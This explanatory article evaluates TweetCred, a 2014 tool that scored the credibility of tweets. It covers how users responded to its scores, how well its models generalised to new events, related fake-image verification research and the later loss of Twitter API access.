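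Users agreed with the score in 40% of the 1,273 responses, asked for a higher one in 49% and asked for a lower one in 11%. Gupta and colleagues highlight a more favourable figure, the 63% of responses in which users agreed with the score or differed from it by no more than two points. They call this 63% of users, but it is a share of responses, and respondents gave nearly five responses each on average.

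Two points is a wide margin on a seven-point scale. If the program and the user each picked a score at random, there would be 49 equally likely pairs, and 29 of them would be within two points of each other. That is 59%. If the program gave every tweet a 4, it would be within two points of a random user 71% of the time. Real users do not choose at random, so these are only rough yardsticks, but they show how little the 63% means. The full results are more informative:

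| Difference between score and user | Responses | Expected from random scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 14.3% |
| 1 point | 8.7% | 24.5% |
| 2 points | 14.3% | 20.4% |
| 3 points | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| 4 points | 10.9% | 12.2% |
| 5 points | 6.5% | 8.2% |
| 6 points | 6.6% | 4.1% |

Exact agreement was well above chance. But users saw the program's score before giving their own opinion and could agree with a single click, so someone who would have chosen a 5 might well have accepted a 4. This would explain why so few people corrected a score by one point. Adding the first two rows largely avoids the problem and gives 49%, compared with 39% by chance. The scores probably reflected users' opinions to some extent, though much less than the 40% suggests.

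The people who responded also chose which tweets to respond to. Gupta and colleagues argue that people are more likely to react to a surprising score, so agreement among all users may have been higher than the responses showed. That is plausible, but users who liked the tool may also have been more willing to respond. The team could have settled this by asking users to rate a random selection of tweets before showing them the scores.

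### Usability and complaints

The team also asked users to complete the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100. TweetCred scored 70 among 67 respondents. MeasuringU, a usability research firm, puts the average for all products at 68 and grades scores from 65 to 71 as a C. The survey measures how easy people find a product to use, so a tool with inaccurate credibility scores could still do well on it.

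By March 2015 the survey had 73 respondents, about half of whom posted on Twitter many times a day. Gupta reports that 78% said they "may like" to use TweetCred in their daily life, a figure that combines the 36% who said yes and the 42% who said maybe. About a quarter found the system too inconsistent.

Users complained most often about low scores for people they already trusted. One wrote that people "who I know are credible, get a low rating on their tweets". TweetCred had no information about a reader's friendships, and the team hoped to let users train their own versions. Another user did not understand what a 3, 4 or 5 meant for an opinion or a joke. Gupta and colleagues accepted that credibility was unclear for tweets that were not news, and suggested showing "not enough information" instead of a number. They also considered using three levels, or marking only tweets with low scores.

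An employee of a city emergency office wrote that they planned to use TweetCred to monitor public safety. Gupta states in her thesis that emergency responders, firefighters and journalists used it effectively, but she includes no study of how they used it and lists an analysis of its use during a real event as future work.

By 28 March 2015, 1,808 people had used TweetCred, 717 of them having started in the first three weeks, and its server had received 14.2 million requests for scores. The thesis also reports 1,654 feedback responses by then, but its percentages are the same, to two decimal places, as those for the first 1,273, so they cannot show whether agreement changed later. The Chrome Web Store's *TweetCred* page lists 134 users and a last update in October 2015.

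Gupta acknowledges in the thesis that she did not analyse false positives, cases in which TweetCred gave a tweet an undeserved high score. In a disaster these could be the most harmful errors. Replying to a reader of Meier's post, the team had suggested that emergency workers use high-scoring information immediately and double-check only the rest. Under that advice, a false report that scored 7 would have been among the least likely to be checked.

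## Reception, tests on new events and later approaches, 2014 to 2026

In July 2013, before TweetCred existed, Craig Silverman reported for the journalism institute Poynter (2013) that the group's Sandy program could identify tweets with fake images with up to 97% accuracy. He included the researchers' caveat that many of the tweets were near-copies, and mentioned their plan for a browser plug-in to detect fake images as people shared them. TweetCred, the plug-in they released the following April, scored the credibility of tweets instead.

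The Washington Post, the New Yorker and the Daily Dot covered TweetCred. Some reports were unclear about what it scored. Doha News wrote that each rating reflected how credible the user was believed to be, but Meier told O'Connor at the Daily Dot that the team kept no list of credible users.

### Software or habits

Adrian Chen reviewed TweetCred in the New Yorker and doubted that software could solve the problem. In a passage that The Dish reprinted in *Tweets You Can Trust*, he blamed "built-in incentives that encourage quick, thoughtless information sharing". He argued that a small number of verified journalists set the pace during breaking news, and that Twitter had given them extra reach. He therefore thought Twitter could remove the blue tick from those who recklessly tweeted false information, and that punishing one prominent journalist this way would probably be enough to warn the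 rest.

The Boston study gives Chen some support, since many of the accounts that spread the fake rumours were verified and could have lost their blue ticks. But accounts with fewer than 300 followers started five of the six rumours. These accounts are unlikely to have had a blue tick, so Chen's remedy would not have worked on them.

He also had some hope that shame would discourage people from sharing fakes. After the press debunked the Sandy pictures, many people who had shared them were embarrassed, and some began posting absurd fakes as a joke. Shame may make people more careful in the next disaster, but it comes too late for the current one. People showed little restraint during Sandy. The fake pictures examined in *Tweet, but Verify* had a median of 261 shares and an average of 671, both higher than for the real ones.

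Meier's view was somewhat similar to Chen's. He told Doha News that TweetCred mattered more for "the behavior change that may result than the actual technology itself", because a score beside each tweet might make people think before retweeting. In his launch post on iRevolutions, he cited studies in which public challenges to a false tweet raised the number of users trying to stop the rumour by 150%. He added that it made a big difference whether people saw the rumour or the denial first. He hoped that TweetCred would speed up Twitter's self-correction, because a program could score a tweet before anyone had investigated it.

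This argument has a gap, because in the studies Meier described, users publicly identified a tweet as false, while TweetCred showed its scores only to people who had sought it out. Harmless personal tweets also scored low, so those people had little reason to treat a low score on a rumour as a warning. Gupta measured response times, agreement with the scores and ease of use, but not whether TweetCred's users passed on fewer rumours.

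Meier stressed that TweetCred was the "very first version", and Gupta called it "a first step" towards the help that social media users expected. She also wrote that better tools would require research into how people judge credibility online. More than ten research groups asked for access to TweetCred's scores through its API.

### Training on 2011, testing on 2013

TweetCred was trained on tweets about events of 2013 and early 2014 but had to score tweets about later events. In one experiment relevant to this task, Gupta trained SVM-rank on the tweets her group had labelled in 2011, tested it on the later set, which she calls the 2013 data, and compared the results with those from training and testing on the same set.

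| Training data | Test data | NDCG, top 25 | NDCG, top 50 | NDCG, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2011 | 0.477 | 0.597 | 0.736 |
| 2013 | 2013 | 0.395 | 0.492 | 0.722 |
| 2011 | 2013 | 0.374 | 0.369 | 0.378 |

Gupta describes the fall, from 0.722 to 0.378 for the top 100, as drastic. The lower score is also barely above 0.36, the score of a random order on a long test list. If her lists were long, what the program learned from 14 events in 2011 barely helped it rank tweets about six later events.

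The size of the fall is less certain, because the 0.722 came from cross-validation, whose shorter test lists can inflate the score for the top 100. The top 25 is a safer comparison. On that measure, the model trained on the right year scored 0.395 and the one trained on the wrong year scored 0.374, so neither did much better than chance.

Gupta suggests that Twitter and the way people used it during major events had changed in two years. That is possible, but the two sets of tweets also differed in other ways. Half of the 2011 events were ordinary news, such as company takeovers, while all the later ones were crises. Different people labelled the tweets, through the group's own website in 2011 and through CrowdFlower for the later set. The labelling scale also changed, from 0–4 to 1–5, but this should not have mattered, because SVM-rank uses only the order of the labels, and both scales put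 the same five kinds of tweet in the same order.

She also points out that many of the ten weightiest features differed between the two models. In fact six of the ten were the same:

| In both models | Only in the 2011 model | Only in the 2013 model |
|---|---|---|
| number of characters | a dollar sign | the word "via" |
| number of different characters | a web address in the author's profile | number of retweets |
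| number of words | author's favourites divided by past tweets | age of the tweet |
| a link | a verified account | author's past tweets divided by followers |
| a location in the author's profile | | |
| accounts followed divided by followers | | |

The dollar sign was the top-ranked feature in 2011. That year's events included the downgrading of US debt, Google's $12.5 billion purchase of Motorola Mobility and a fall in the share price of the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch, so a dollar sign was probably a good clue that a tweet contained business news. It would be much less useful for tweets about a typhoon. Even the six features that both models used may have had different weights in each.

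Gupta could have run a better experiment by training the program on five of the six later events, testing it on the sixth, and repeating this for each event. The same workforce had labelled all six, and the events were only months apart, so a poor result would have suggested that the new event was the cause rather than two years of change on Twitter. She does not report such a test. She concluded that the 2011 data were out of date and built TweetCred on the later tweets alone. If two years of change could make the 2011 model fail, its replacement would presumably also become less accurate unless the team retrained it.

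### From Sandy to Boston

A few weeks before TweetCred's release, another group published a direct test of the Sandy method on a new event. In *Challenges of Computational Verification in Social Multimedia*, Boididou, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2014) set out to build on Gupta's classifier and had trouble reproducing its results. The group consisted of computer scientists at CERTH, a research centre in Greece, and journalism researchers at City University London. Their program, like Gupta's, classified tweets by whether the picture they carried was fake or genuine, not by whether readers believed it.

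Boididou and her co-authors collected the Sandy tweets again, using the search service Topsy and starting from 16 fake and 70 real pictures that news sites and blogs had identified. Gupta had searched by web address, but they turned each image into a compact numerical description and searched for others that closely matched it. After removing the wrong matches by hand, about 5% of the total, they had 10,757 tweets with fake pictures and 3,540 with real ones.

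For the Boston bombing, the researchers gathered pictures of people named as suspects, 22 real ones showing the bombers and 18 fake ones showing innocent people. They found only 460 tweets with the real pictures and 281 with the fake ones. They explain that fakes are hard to collect afterwards because users delete them and Twitter suspends accounts.

They used nearly the same features as Gupta, adding the number of retweets, and ran three increasingly difficult tests. They began with ordinary cross-validation on the Sandy tweets. Next they trained the program on tweets about some of the Sandy pictures and tested it on tweets about others, so that it could not succeed by recognising copies. Finally they trained it on Sandy and tested it on Boston. These are the accuracies for a decision tree, the type of program behind Gupta's 97%:

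| Test | Tweet features | User features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation on Sandy | 81.4% | 67.7% | 80.7% |
| Sandy pictures not used in training | 73.8% | 51.1% | 65.1% |
| Trained on Sandy, tested on Boston | 55.1% | 50.1% | 54.1% |

Two other algorithms gave a similar pattern, and the best result on Boston was 58.8%. Boididou and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% that random guessing would give, but the fair baseline may be higher, because they do not say whether they used equal numbers of fake and real tweets in the last two tests. If they used all the Boston tweets, a program that called every picture real would have been right 62% of the time, more often than any of their algorithms. Calling every Sandy picture fake would have been right for 75% of the tweets they collected, about the same as their best score on unseen Sandy pictures.

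Adding user features made the program less accurate on new pictures. The decision tree's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 65.1%, and the accuracy of another algorithm, KStar, fell from 75.3% to 53.3%. The program had probably learned quirks of the accounts that shared the training pictures. Any system that relies on author features, as TweetCred partly did, could have the same problem.

The researchers could not explain why they reached only 81% in cross-validation when Gupta had reported 97%. They wrote that a different collection of tweets could account for some of the gap. One likely reason is that their image search also found re-uploaded pictures. People tend to post these with new captions, so the program had fewer identical sentences to recognise.

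The Boston result does not show how TweetCred would have done. Sandy's fakes were mostly spectacular scenes, such as sharks in flooded streets, while Boston's were photographs of people wrongly accused of murder. A program trained on Sandy might do better on another hurricane. TweetCred was trained on six events, which should have helped. It also predicted whether people would believe a tweet, which may vary less from event to event than whether the tweet is true. Still, accuracy fell from 97% to close to guessing when another team tested on a different disaster.

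### A shared test for fake pictures

The Sandy and Boston tweets later became part of a public competition. In *Verifying Multimedia Use at MediaEval 2015*, Boididou, Andreadou and colleagues (2015) describe a task in which research teams received tweets with images or videos and had to decide whether each image or video showed what the tweet claimed. A genuine photograph of an older event counted as fake, such as a picture of a 2009 art installation that circulated during Sandy.

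The competition allowed teams to use much more evidence than TweetCred did. They received features of the tweet and its author, along with forensic measurements of the image, such as traces left when someone edits a JPEG file and saves it again. Those traces can reveal that a shark was pasted into a photograph of a street, but not that an old photograph has a new caption. Teams could use human help if it was fast enough to be practical, and they could answer "unknown". They could also link to web pages that supported their verdict, whereas TweetCred gave a score within seconds but no reasons for it.

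The training data were lopsided, however. They covered 11 events, but Sandy supplied 93% of the tweets with real pictures and 79% of those with fake ones. Boston supplied the rest of the real ones. The other nine events, which included the disappearance of a Malaysia Airlines flight and the Sochi Olympics, had 1,284 fake tweets and no real ones. A program could therefore learn to label any tweet about something other than Sandy or Boston as fake, including real tweets about a new emergency.

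The scoring also favoured programs that tended to label tweets fake. The main measures were precision, recall and the F-score, which combines the two. Fakes made up 2,564 of the 3,781 tweets in the test set, so a program that called everything fake would have had a precision of 68%, a recall of 100% and an F-score of 0.81. The organisers also left out tweets that shared a fake picture in order to debunk it or joke about it. That made the labels cleaner, but a tool working on live tweets would encounter many of both kinds.

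Later work combined several kinds of evidence. Boididou, Middleton and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Information with Multimedia Content on Twitter*, compared three automatic approaches on the 2015 and 2016 competition data and found that combining their outputs worked better than using any one alone. REVEAL, the European project that supported the 2015 task, also produced a free assistant for journalists. *Tool for journalists* explains that the assistant examines a tweet's language, punctuation and images to judge whether it is true, and that its intended users would then contact eyewitnesses. The TweetCred team had gone further, suggesting that emergency workers could immediately use information from tweets with high scores.

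Another browser plug-in, *Credtwi*, also focused on whether people believe tweets, but it relied on users' own judgments. It placed short credibility questionnaires in users' Twitter feeds, and participants rated tweets on various topics for a week. This approach can show what readers find credible, which Gupta had said researchers needed to understand, but it does not protect people reading about a disaster as it happens.

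*The Web of False Information* (2018), a survey of research on online falsehoods, cites the Sandy study as evidence that automatic methods can help to separate fake images from real ones. It misstates one of the study's statistics, saying that 90% of the fake images came from the top 0.3% of users, when the 90% was a share of retweets. The survey also reports the 58% accuracy that Boididou and her co-authors got on a new event, and describes generalising from one event to another as extremely hard.

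### The end of free tweets

All of this research depended on cheap access to Twitter's data. In early February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that it would charge for its API. Musk soon promised that bots "providing good content" could keep free access, but Michigan Public (2023) reported that researchers got no exemption. Kate Starbird, who had led the study of the three Boston rumours, was among those affected. Research institutions, advocacy groups and individual researchers signed an open letter asking the company to maintain access.

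Indicator, a publication on online deception, explained that the new free plan let programs post tweets but not request them. For $100 a month, a customer could collect 10,000 tweets, which Nieman Lab put at 0.3% of what researchers had been able to collect free in a single day. Collecting the 7.9 million tweets in the Boston study would have taken about 66 years on that plan. Plans for large organisations cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month.

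TweetCred could not have worked on the free plan, because its server had to request each tweet's full record before scoring it. The $100 plan's 10,000 tweets a month would have been enough for only a few regular users, since TweetCred's users had requested an average of about 7,900 scores each by March 2015.

TweetCred can no longer run in an up-to-date copy of Chrome because the browser has dropped support for the extension's format. Gupta and colleagues last updated it on 8 October 2015, years before Chrome introduced its current extension format, Manifest V3. Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* states that Chrome turned off all extensions in the previous format in July 2025, with no way for users to turn them back on, and sets 31 August 2026 as the date for removing the remaining ones from its store.

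Developers of small tools have recently regained a way to read tweets. Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, reports that X now lets hobbyists and developers of applications with few users pay for what they read instead of a flat fee of $200 or $5,000. A new TweetCred for a few hundred people might be affordable on those terms. Its developers would have to write a new extension. The 2011 model's performance on tweets from 2013 suggests they would also have to label new tweets before they could trust its scores.
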